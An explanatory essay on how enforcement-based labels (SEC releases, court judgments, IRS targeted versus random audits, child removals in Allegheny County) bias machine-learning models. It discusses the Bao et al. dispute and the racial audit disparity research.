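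Money explains part of this. Between 1991 and 2001, the number of cases opened by the SEC's enforcement division rose 65%, while its staff grew 27%. SEC officials told government auditors that travel was a significant cost, and the agency brought actions against a larger share of companies in counties closer to its offices. But counties within 100 km of an office had about 0.1 fewer restating companies each than more distant counties, against an average of about 0.34. (Kedia and Rajgopal describe distant counties as three and a half times as likely to have a restatement, but that figure divides a number per county by a rate per company.) A model trained on enforcement actions would therefore tend to rate companies near an SEC office as riskier, although they restated less.

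Distance matters less once a company has restated its accounts. Being within 100 km raised the likelihood of enforcement by only 3.8% of its average level. Press coverage seems to matter more, because adding it to the statistical model raised a measure of fit from 20% to 33%. Journalists may have found evidence that makes a case easier to win, and front-page scandals put pressure on the agency to act. Journalists also write more about worse frauds, so some of the effect could be due to how serious the fraud was.

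In 2007 the SEC raised its six district offices to the same rank as its regional offices. *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) treats this as a shift in the intensity of enforcement. A training set that spans 2007 therefore mixes labels from before and after the change.

Politics and reputation also affect which cases the SEC pursues. *Government preferences and SEC enforcement* reports that large employers are less likely to face an SEC action than other companies of similar size, accounting quality and distance from an SEC office. After an internal scandal became public, the SEC offices involved opened more investigations and issued more releases, perhaps to repair their standing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* argues that the intended audience was the agency's leadership and Congress, because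 outsiders couldn't see how many investigations each office had opened. Those offices produced extra fraud labels for a reason unrelated to any rise in fraud.

Finally, an investigation has to end in a charge. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2011 that nearly half of the agency's preliminary inquiries closed without becoming formal investigations. These inquiries are generally confidential, so researchers can't tell whether the SEC cleared an uncharged company, suspected it but couldn't build a case, or never looked at it. Most companies that the SEC charges settle without admitting or denying guilt. A positive label therefore records an allegation that the SEC thought was strong enough to pursue and that the company usually chose not to fight.

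Even a notorious fraud may not get its own enforcement release. Enron's chief executive and finance chief both went to prison, but Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, found no release about either man and none specifically about the company, perhaps because Enron went bankrupt soon after its fraud was exposed.

### How much fraud never gets a label

The collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of other large US public companies. After Enron's fraud emerged in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine their books carefully. Journalists and short-sellers were also looking for similar frauds at other companies.

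The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than the other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all their fraud, then the share of fraud that normally comes to light is the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's clients.

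That share was 52% for misconduct that led to an SEC release, 47% for securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits, 34% for restatements that went beyond clerical errors and 29% for fraud that auditors exposed. The last two fit the method best, and combining them gave 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

The first assumption held up fairly well. Andersen's clients had shown no more detected fraud than other companies before 2001, and the two groups looked alike again in 2004–2006, once the attention had faded. The second is surely too strong, since scrutiny never exposes every fraud, so the true shares are probably lower. The figure for releases is the least reliable because it comes from only 59 cases, and because new auditors can expose a fraud but can't make the SEC prosecute it.

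The economists also estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 would then be committing fraud and about 33 would be caught. A researcher who labels the remaining 967 as honest would be right about 93% of them, but the 67 mislabeled companies would be two-thirds of all the fraudulent ones. If a model correctly flags one of those 67, the test will count it as a false alarm.

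### Swapping one set of labels for another

Researchers can also take labels from restatements or shareholder lawsuits. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, 2017) describes a comparison of four popular databases that together underlie more than 150 papers. Two cover restatements, one covers lawsuits and one covers SEC releases. Karpoff and his co-authors ran standard tests of what happens to a company around the time its misconduct emerges, using events from one database, then repeated them with events from another. The results replicated only 39% of the time.

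They checked the databases against detailed histories of 1,243 cases in which the SEC or the Justice Department had penalised a company. Each database was missing, or effectively missing, between 13% and 61% of the events it was meant to contain. These figures can't include fraud that the authorities never pursued, because the histories come from enforcement. An earlier version, *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014), warned users that SEC lawyers' career considerations and distance from an SEC office influence which cases the histories contain.

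In *Financial misstatement detection*, Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of labels affects a model. They took 32,443 annual reports from 1998 to 2008 and labelled them twice, once from SEC releases and once from Audit Analytics, a commercial database of restatements. The two sources gave similar totals, 421 and 457 positives, but different trends. Between 2002 and 2008, the number of positives fell from 57 to 17 according to the releases and rose from 55 to 67 according to the restatements. The sources measure somewhat different things, since restatements include honest errors, but anyone using these labels to judge whether misreporting was growing would reach opposite conclusions depending on the source.

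The researchers trained models on three years of reports at a time and tested them on the next year. Models that read the reports' text did much better than models that used financial figures, and they did better with release labels than with restatement labels. The researchers suspected that the text models were recognising companies, because a misstatement often affects several years of reports and a company's reports tend to repeat its name and products. When they retrained the models with the company's name as the only feature, performance was almost identical.

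The researchers then limited the training labels to what a user would have known at the time. Someone predicting misstatements for 2003 could train only on those that had come to light by then. The researchers used restatement dates to change a positive training label to negative whenever the correction came after the test year. This flipped almost 40% of the positives, including about half of those from the year just before the test. The text models got much worse, and every model they tried ended up with similarly low scores. The earlier, higher scores came partly from training on the outcomes of investigations that had not yet finished.

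### One fraud, several rows: the dispute over Bao et al.

The same weakness led to a long argument over the best-known model in this field. Bao, Ke and colleagues (summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) trained a large set of decision trees on 28 raw figures from companies' accounts, using SEC releases as labels. Walker (2021) reran their program in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*. The dataset has 146,045 company-years, of which 964, or 0.7%, fall under one of 413 release cases. For each year from 2003 to 2008, the test took the 1% of companies with the highest scores, about 60 a year, and counted a hit whenever a release covered that company in that year. The model had 16 hits, and an older, much simpler statistical model had 9.

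A single fraud can fill several rows of such a dataset. If a release covers 2000 to 2004, a model trained on the company's 2001 accounts can correctly flag its 2003 accounts by recognising similar figures. To address this, Bao and colleagues report that where a fraud spanned the training and test years, they recoded its training years as honest. This reproduces the labels a user would have had at the time, before the release existed.

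The program found these frauds by matching case numbers, but 17 of the 413 cases had two numbers, one for years before a gap in the accounting data and one for years after. For instance, the SEC's 2006 release 2504 concerned the car-parts maker Delphi, which appeared in the dataset as case 25041 in the training years and 25042 in the test years. The program therefore found no match and left the training label in place. Ten of the 16 hits came from those 17 cases. Walker restored the original numbers and changed nothing else.

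| Version | Hits, Bao and colleagues' model | Hits, older model |
|---|---|---|
| Original article, 2020 | 16 | 9 |
| Walker's rerun, 2021 | 9 | – |
| Bao and colleagues' erratum, 2022 | 10 | 8 |
| Walker's figures after the erratum, 2022 | 8 | 8 |

Bao, Ke and colleagues, in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, disputed that the issue affected their conclusions. Walker, in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, replied that they had still given no reason for the double numbering. Bao, Ke and colleagues later published an erratum that called it a coding error. Gow calculated that the correction changed the new model from 75% better than the old one to 13% worse on a measure that rewards placing frauds near the top of the list. On AUROC, which covers the whole ranking, the new model was still about 8% better. Gow wanted the journal to retract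 the article, which would not require a finding of misconduct, and consider republishing a corrected version.

So which model looked better depended on 17 case numbers, which shows how thin these labels are. Bao and colleagues also ended their sample in 2008 because, they explained, regulators had cut back enforcement of accounting fraud from around 2009, which made undetected cases more likely. This shift in the SEC's priorities made its later labels unusable.

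### The case for the releases, and a benchmark built on them

Still, the SEC releases are linked to fraud charges much more often than the entries in the other databases. Restatement databases contain many honest mistakes, and shareholders sometimes sue on weak grounds. In the 2014 figures from Karpoff and colleagues, 46% of the SEC releases had no link to a fraud charge, against 89% and 98% in the two restatement databases and 90% in the database of lawsuits. A researcher who wants well-documented examples of deliberate misreporting should probably start with the SEC. Zavitsanos and colleagues also thought that deliberate misstatements were easier for a model to distinguish from ordinary accounts, though their company-name test suggests another reason for the higher scores.

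But this argument applies only to the positive labels, and it doesn't show that prosecuted frauds are typical of other frauds. Yust and his co-authors suggest combining SEC actions with screened private lawsuits, which would at least add cases that the agency did not pursue.

Tests of language models now use the same material. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built *AuditFraudBench* from 84 SEC cases. They argue that the releases are highly credible labels because each one states the company, the period, the accounting treatment and the financial impact. They kept only cases with a clear period and a detailed mechanism that they could trace to the company's filings, so the benchmark leans further towards frauds that are easy to describe.

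The benchmark contains no honest companies. In one task, a model reads management's explanation for a change in profits and decides whether it is correct. All 34 explanations are wrong, so a program that always answered "wrong" would get full marks, as did five of the eight models tested. Liu and colleagues warn readers to treat those scores with care.

In another task, the model reads a passage from a company's report and decides whether it is misleading. The benchmark labels all 294 passages misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 called only 4% of them misleading, and the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, reached 24.5%. Liu and colleagues see this as a failure to notice what companies leave out. One passage, from the newspaper group Tribune, says that revenue rose by 2%, or $131 million, because of improvements in publishing, broadcasting and other businesses. The benchmark labels it misleading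 because two Tribune papers had inflated their circulation figures. That fact is in the release but not in the passage, and an honest newspaper group could have printed the same words.

The low scores therefore don't show that the models are bad at spotting deception. The benchmark contains no honest reports, so it can't measure false accusations, and a model that called every company report misleading would get the top score.

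### Predicting charges from court records

Criminal "charge prediction" goes further, because its labels come only from cases that reached a judgment. The model reads a description of the facts and outputs the offence. One of the largest datasets, CAIL2018, contains more than 2.6 million criminal cases published by China's Supreme People's Court, labelled with the law articles, charges and prison terms in each judgment. Such a dataset can't include cases that prosecutors dropped before trial, because they have no judgment. An acquittal does produce a judgment, but it has no sentence and would need its own label. Without that label and enough acquittals to train on, a model that chooses from a list of charges will name an offence for any facts, including those on which a court would acquit.

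## Tax audits: random checks against targeted ones

Most audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) target returns it suspects, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample, which gives the IRS a kind of label that police departments and the SEC lack. Between 2010 and 2014 the sample included roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, or about 2% of all audits for tax year 2014. Examiners check each sampled return almost line by line. The program samples some kinds of return at higher rates than others, but the IRS knows those rates and can weight the results to represent taxpayers as a whole.

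Random audits therefore show what errors taxpayers make, while targeted audits show which taxpayers the agency pursues. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, compared the two using about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, records of 780,000 targeted audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record race or use it to select returns.

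### Measuring a gap without knowing anyone's race

The researchers estimated the chance that each filer was Black from the filer's first name, surname and census block group (an area of 600 to 3,000 people). By Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, and a filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood are 3, 2 and 4 times as common among Black people as among others. The odds are then 0.12/0.88 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3, which is a chance of 77%. The method assumes that the clues are independent among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true.

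They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first method counts the filer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than other people with the same estimated chance of being Black. For example, in a group where every filer has an estimated 50% chance of being Black, the method would find no gap even if every audit fell on a Black taxpayer.

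The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the estimated chance that a filer is Black, then takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. This gives a gap of 1.34 percentage points. The estimate is too high if the names and neighbourhoods that suggest a filer is Black are also linked to higher audit rates for another reason, such as low income.

Let D be the true gap, C whether the IRS audited the return, B whether the filer is Black and b the estimated chance. In a large enough sample, if the chances are accurate,

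first estimate = D − E[Cov(C, B | b)] ÷ Var(B),

second estimate = D + E[Cov(C, b | B)] ÷ Var(b).

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the estimates. To check their signs, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both were positive among taxpayers overall and among the group that mattered most, people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

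The EITC is a tax credit for low and middle earners, worth up to $6,143 in 2014 for a family with three or more children. It is refundable, so a claimant who owes less tax than the credit is worth receives the difference in cash. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of other filers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Between 70% and 73% of the gap arises among claimants, where the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

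Black claimants tended to underreport more tax, but this doesn't fully explain why the IRS audited them more often. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often, in every band from zero upwards. Targeted audits alone couldn't show this, because they produce labels only for the returns the IRS selected. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to estimate how common each size of error was in each group, then combined these estimates with the targeted audits through Bayes' rule.

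### Ranking the same returns by two targets

To find out why, the researchers simulated audit rules on the randomly audited returns that claimed the EITC, because the correct tax on each was known. They weighted these returns to represent the whole population. For each rule, they ranked the returns, selected from the top down until they reached the real audit rate of 1.45%, and counted the Black and non-Black claimants selected.

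They ranked the returns by two rules, one using total underreported tax from any source and the other using only overclaimed refundable credits. They ran each rule twice, once with the true amounts from the random audits, which no agency could know in advance, and once with predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They trained the forest on those audits, with largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns.

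| How the rule picks returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Total underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. Two invented returns show how this can happen even when every label is correct. Ana runs a cleaning business and leaves much of its income off her return. Ben claims a credit for his girlfriend's son, who lives with them, but the rules don't allow it because the couple isn't married.

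| Return | Overclaimed credits | Other tax owed | Total underreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Ben | $5,000 | $500 | $5,500 |

A model trained on the last column sends the auditor to Ana, while one trained on the first column sends the auditor to Ben. Both could be perfectly accurate, and they differ only in the enforcement objective.

The random audits contain many cases like Ana's and Ben's. Among the returns that the true-amount rules picked, 86% of those with the most underreported tax had hidden business income, and 80% of those with the most overclaimed credits had listed a child or other dependent who didn't qualify. Errors over dependents were more common among Black claimants, at about 27% against 16% for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues did not study the reasons, but they point to lower marriage rates combined with rules like the one that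 disqualified Ben's claim. The largest amounts of hidden business income belonged disproportionately to claimants who were not Black. Because the law caps how much credit anyone can overclaim but unreported income has no limit, a few returns like Ana's dominate any ranking by total tax.

The IRS's formula is confidential, but there is good circumstantial evidence that it targets overclaimed refundable credits. Government documents describe the IRS's main EITC selection program as a search for people who don't qualify for these credits, and the simulated credit rule produces a racial gap close to the real one. This objective doesn't explain the whole gap, since the real gap was 1.96 points and a perfect ranking by overclaimed credits would give 1.08.

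Prediction errors may account for some of the remainder. For example, the IRS checks claimed children against birth records, and records for children on Black taxpayers' returns are substantially more likely to lack the father's details. Without those details, an eligible father can appear unrelated to his own child. Better data might therefore narrow the gap even if the IRS kept its present objective.

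### Cheap audits and the no-change rate

The credit objective has the advantage of selecting cheaper audits, which the totals don't show. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average. An audit of any other EITC return cost $23.09, because examiners can handle most of those by mail. At these costs, each dollar of examiner time recovers about $32 from Ana and $238 from Ben. Switching from predicted credits to predicted total tax would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and make the average audit roughly ten times as expensive. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short run.

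The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the IRS chose which claims for refundable credits to audit in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). The division that handled these audits worked entirely by mail. A planning model used the results of past audits to set the number of audits of each type. An automated program then flagged suspicious returns, and a second model, trained on past audits, scored them by how likely an audit was to change them. The IRS judged the program mainly by its *no-change rate*, the share of audits that left a return as the taxpayer filed it.

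The IRS has good reason to want a low rate of audits that find nothing, since each one burdens an honest person and wastes an examiner's time. But it also records a change when the taxpayer never answers its letters. Each year from 2017 to 2022, 25% to 36% of the program's audits closed this way. If the audit began before the refund went out, the IRS keeps the money.

Suppose 100 people get a letter. 30 never reply, 60 reply and owe money, and 10 prove their returns correct. The official no-change rate is 10%, but among people who replied it is 14%. If half of the 30 who never replied had filed correct returns, 25 of the 100 returns were correct. A model trained on these results learns to predict a mix of who makes mistakes and who doesn't reply. In terms of the earlier formula, the verdict rule convicts some innocent people, and more of them in groups that respond less.

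IRS officials told GAO that their own research found Black taxpayers less likely to respond to audits. People on low incomes also move more often and have more trouble producing documents. The officials added that past research had not suggested that many of the claimants who did not respond were eligible, and they estimated that nonresponse led to errors being overstated to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers. If they are right, nonresponse inflates the number of violations but does little to distort the racial comparison. GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without unanswered audits, which would at least show how much of the measured success comes from nonresponse.

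Aiming for a low no-change rate also favors small, likely errors over large, uncertain ones. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 20% chance of a $10,000 error. A classifier, which predicts the chance of an error, ranks the first return higher. A regression model, which predicts the amount, ranks the second higher because its expected error is $2,000 rather than $450. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested this choice on IRS data in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* and found that predicting the amount moved audits towards people with high incomes and raised more revenue. But when Elzayn and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on overclaimed credits, they found no sign that the choice drove the racial gap among EITC claimants.

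### The agency's reasons, and what it changed

IRS officials told GAO that they audit so many EITC claimants mainly because the audits are narrow and quick, so the agency can do more of them, and because claims for the credit have a high error rate. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) supports the second reason, reporting that the IRS improperly paid out 26.5% of the money for refundable credits overall in 2025, about $28.1 billion, up from 21.9% in 2024.

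The IRS is also accountable to others for overclaimed credits. Officials said it must send the White House budget office an annual plan for reducing improper payments, and the high EITC audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. Still, Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. The law on improper payments in effect sets a minimum number of random EITC audits and lets the agency decide how many targeted ones to do.

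In 2023 the IRS began its own research into audit disparities, which confirmed the racial gap. That September it promised more scrutiny of wealthy people, partnerships and large corporations, and planned fewer mail audits focused on certain refundable credits. In 2024 it replaced the scoring model it had used since 2009. The old model could give a return a lower risk score than another return even if it broke all the same rules and more. In a pilot, which the IRS also measured by revenue, the new model picked largely different returns and achieved a lower no-change rate. But a high share of its audits ended by default, a category that includes unanswered letters, so the apparent improvement may partly come from better predicting which taxpayers won't respond.

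The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO lists them all as open. In its January 2025 updates, the IRS said it planned to start reporting three versions of the no-change rate in June 2025 and to include guidance on racial and other disparities in its 2026 work plan.

### What random audits cost and miss

The IRS audits some taxpayers at random for research. They may have to hire a tax professional and spend a long time gathering documents, although nobody suspected them of anything. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) likens them to guinea pigs and proposes paying those whose returns prove correct. The Treasury also loses the money that the same examiners could have recovered from returns more likely to understate tax.

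Random audits also miss some underreported tax. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that audit results for 2014 to 2016 implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year. The IRS then adjusted this estimate statistically for what examiners had overlooked, raising it to $278 billion. Nearly half of the final figure comes from the adjustment, and the IRS had not analysed why its examiners miss so much.

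Random selection removes the selection policy's effect on the labels but not the verdict rule's. A wealthy taxpayer's hidden account may escape either kind of audit, and a parent with no papers to prove where a child lived may fail either kind. Elzayn and colleagues note that the evasion audits are known to miss is concentrated at the top of the income distribution, so it should matter little for a comparison among EITC claimants. Missing paperwork is a greater concern for that comparison, because the finding that Black claimants make more errors about dependents relies on examiners' verdicts.

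An agency can reduce the cost of random checks by combining them with targeted ones. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2023) treats IRS audit selection as a single problem with two goals, recovering money and estimating how much tax the whole population underreports. The principle is to favour returns with large predicted errors while giving every return a known, nonzero chance of selection. The estimate weights each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection.

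Suppose an agency can audit 100 of 1,000 returns. A model flags 100 returns, which underreport $4,000 each on average, and the other 900 underreport $500 each. The true total is $850,000.

| Plan | Audits of flagged / other returns | Tax found | What it reveals about the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged returns only | 100 / 0 | $400,000 | nothing about the other 900 |
| Purely random | 10 / 90 | $85,000 | an unbiased estimate |
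| Mixed | 55 / 45 | $242,500 | an unbiased estimate |

Under the mixed plan, each audited return stands for 100/55 returns if it was flagged and 900/45, or 20, if it was not. On average the audits find $220,000 in the flagged group and $22,500 in the other. These scale up to $400,000 and $450,000, which add up to the correct total of $850,000. The agency recovers nearly three times as much as it would from a purely random sample. However, one unusual result among the 45 unflagged returns is counted 20 times, so a plan that audits too few unflagged returns gives an unbiased but very erratic estimate. On IRS data, Henderson and colleagues' method recovered amounts comparable to those of standard approaches while keeping the population estimate unbiased.

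The IRS has since piloted an AI method for choosing returns for the random audit program, but GAO found that the agency had not documented key components of the method. Documentation matters more here than in most AI projects because the IRS can weight the results correctly only if it knows each return's chance of selection.

### Selection in 2026

The IRS now has far fewer people to produce labels from either random or targeted audits. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. In fiscal 2025 the IRS started about 30% fewer individual audits, and audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Treasury officials replied that enforcement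 revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

The cuts also changed which audits take place. Audits of partnerships, a priority in 2023, fell 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). A model trained on recent targeted audits will have far fewer partnership errors to learn from, however common those errors are. Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, says the agency uses technology to target audits more efficiently. In September, *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) described audits as concentrated at both ends of the income scale, with middle earners least likely to be audited.

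The IRS still lists random sampling among its selection methods in *Compliance presence*, but its estimate of the "tax gap", the best-known product of the random audits, is overdue. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The estimates have always come late, and the one for 2014 to 2016 appeared in 2022. The IRS was due to publish the figure for 2023 in autumn 2025, but on 17 November 2026 the estimate for 2022 was still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, suspects that the IRS is holding the 2023 figure back because collections may be falling. That figure couldn't show the effect of cuts made in 2025, but it would give later years a baseline. Bisignano prefers to focus on the "addressable tax gap". That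 might help the agency plan its work, but what counts as addressable depends partly on which cases the IRS has the staff and the will to pursue.

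## Welfare agencies: child removal in Allegheny County and fraud checks in Amsterdam

The danger a child will face over the next two years depends partly on what the authorities do, whereas the tax due on a return is a fixed amount that a later audit can uncover. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the first technical report on a tool that scores calls to a child-protection hotline, describes the ideal training data. After the first call about each family, the agency would do nothing for two years and then record which children had come to harm. No agency could do that, so the developers used removal, meaning placement in foster care, as a substitute label for harm.

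### How a call becomes a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. For other calls, which mostly concern neglect, a screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator, and the tool gives them a score from 1 to 20.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that the county introduced in November 2018. The developers began with 82,211 records, one for each child in each call between April 2010 and July 2014, and kept the 45,801 from calls that the county had investigated. The label is 1 if the child went into foster care within two years. The model kept 126 of 451 possible predictors, including earlier calls about the family, time in the county jail, juvenile probation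 and use of mental-health services. The developers ranked the predicted probabilities and divided the ranking into twenty equal bands, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%.

The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the household. If that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the software sets the call to "investigate", and a supervisor who disagrees has to override it. If every child scores 12 or less and is at least seven years old, the default is not to investigate.

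The developers had considered other labels. Deaths and near-deaths are closest to the harm everyone wants to prevent, but over about five years only 21 children had such an incident more than 50 days after a call, far too few to train on. Official findings of maltreatment were not defined in a very meaningful way for neglect calls. The 2016 version also predicted whether someone would call about the child again. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped that label because repeat calls can come from custody disputes, and because Black children are more over-represented in calls than at any other stage.

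### What a judge can and cannot correct

Removal is an action by the child-welfare system, and Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that their model may predict the system's response instead of the underlying danger. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that a judge decides on placements and that lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. It therefore considers the removal label "reasonably independent" of its own child-welfare staff.

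Court review makes the positive labels in Allegheny County more trustworthy, but not the negative ones. A child gets a positive label only if a screener sends an investigator, the investigator finds the home unsafe, the county seeks removal and a judge agrees. The judge can refuse a removal that the county should not have requested, so fewer safe children get a positive label. But a judge can't order the removal of a child whom no investigator visited, or whom an investigator wrongly thought safe. A negative label can mean that the child was safe, that help from the county made the child safe, or that nobody noticed the danger.

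Training only on investigated calls deals with part of the selection problem, but not the part caused by unrecorded hunches like the inspectors' in the two-district example. In the 2016 version, the caller's allegation probably had the same effect, because screeners relied heavily on it and the model had no data on it. The 2018 version includes allegations but still lacks whatever else a screener hears on the phone.

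The tool's scores also affect which families the county investigates, and removals mostly follow investigations, so the tool influences the removals it predicts. This could create a feedback loop like the one in police patrols. But the labels for the 2018 version end on 31 July 2016, just before the tool went into use, so the tool can't have affected them. It could affect the labels of a model trained on later records. The county also hides the score from investigators and courts, which prevents it from directly swaying a removal. Families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores either, as the Pulitzer Center notes, so they can contest a removal in front of the judge but not the score that helped start the investigation.

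The loop would be weaker than one in which officers go where the software sends them, because screeners don't always follow the tool. Under the 2016 version, the county investigated 61% of calls that the tool marked as "mandatory" and 31% of those it rated low. During that version's first year, a glitch showed screeners some wrong scores, but their decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones they saw, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of discussions among caseworkers, who ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones but seldom changed a decision to match a score. They explained disagreements by pointing out that the algorithm relied too much on a family's history and had no information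 about the context.

### The hospital check

The developers tested whether the scores relate to anything outside the child-welfare system by linking the calls to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The county does not produce these records. With the 2016 version of the tool, 0.65% of children who scored 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of children who scored 1. The two rates should have been about the same if the tool had learned only the county's habits and those habits had nothing to do with children's wellbeing, so the check is good evidence against that extreme possibility.

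The link to hospital visits is weaker evidence that the tool measures neglect. More than 99% of the children with the top score had no such visit. Teenagers harm themselves more often than small children do, so some of the difference may come from age. The model also uses mental-health records, which could help it find a distressed teenager whose parents are doing nothing wrong. Much neglect, such as leaving a young child alone, never leads to a hospital visit. A model trained on labels that mix real danger with the county's habits would pass the same test.

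Vaithianathan and colleagues repeated the check for the 2018 version and added cancer as a placebo outcome, because neglect doesn't cause it. The table gives odds ratios for hospital visits after a call, comparing children on high-risk calls with the rest. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
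| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Self-harm or suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

They saw no strong link with cancer and concluded that the tool picks out children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. That is hard to reconcile with the last column, where a high-risk call among children who are not Black is at least as strongly associated with cancer as with injury from abuse. The cancer figure is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.43 excludes 1. The association may be due to chance, or sick children may see more doctors and nurses, who then call the hotline or record injuries that would otherwise go unrecorded. More contact with doctors and nurses could also explain some of the link with injuries.

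Among Black children, the placebo test gives the expected result, but all the other associations are weaker. One explanation is that their removals depend more on the system's practices and less on danger. Another is that Black children on lower-scoring calls also face more danger than other children on such calls, which would lower the odds ratios even if the label measured danger equally well for both groups. The odds ratios can't distinguish between these explanations.

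The hospital records were more useful for choosing between labels. In the 2016 version, using the model that predicted repeat calls alongside the removal model identified children with injuries no better than the removal model alone, which gave the developers another reason to drop the repeat-call model.

### Racial gaps under the tool and before it

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the model, along with data very similar to its training records. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* found that the tool's rules would label 33% of Black households and 20% of other households "high risk". The difference was much smaller for individual children's scores, but it grew when the tool gave each household the score of its highest-scoring child.

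The ACLU describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score puts the whole family in the high-risk group. Larger families are more likely to include a high-scoring child. If each child independently had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of including at least one who did. The real increase is smaller because siblings share much of their history. Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the whole racial gap.

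The ACLU then retrained the model without juvenile probation records, which affect 27% of calls about Black households and 9% of calls about others. The AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have dropped these records and still predicted removal almost as well. The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no answer by the time it published.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the county's decisions before and after it adopted the tool. Before, screeners investigated calls about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than calls about white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Compared with abuse calls, which the county always investigates, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, though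 this result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Most of the change occurred among the highest-scoring calls, which screeners investigate by default. The screening gap across all calls later widened again, but the improvement among high-scoring calls lasted.

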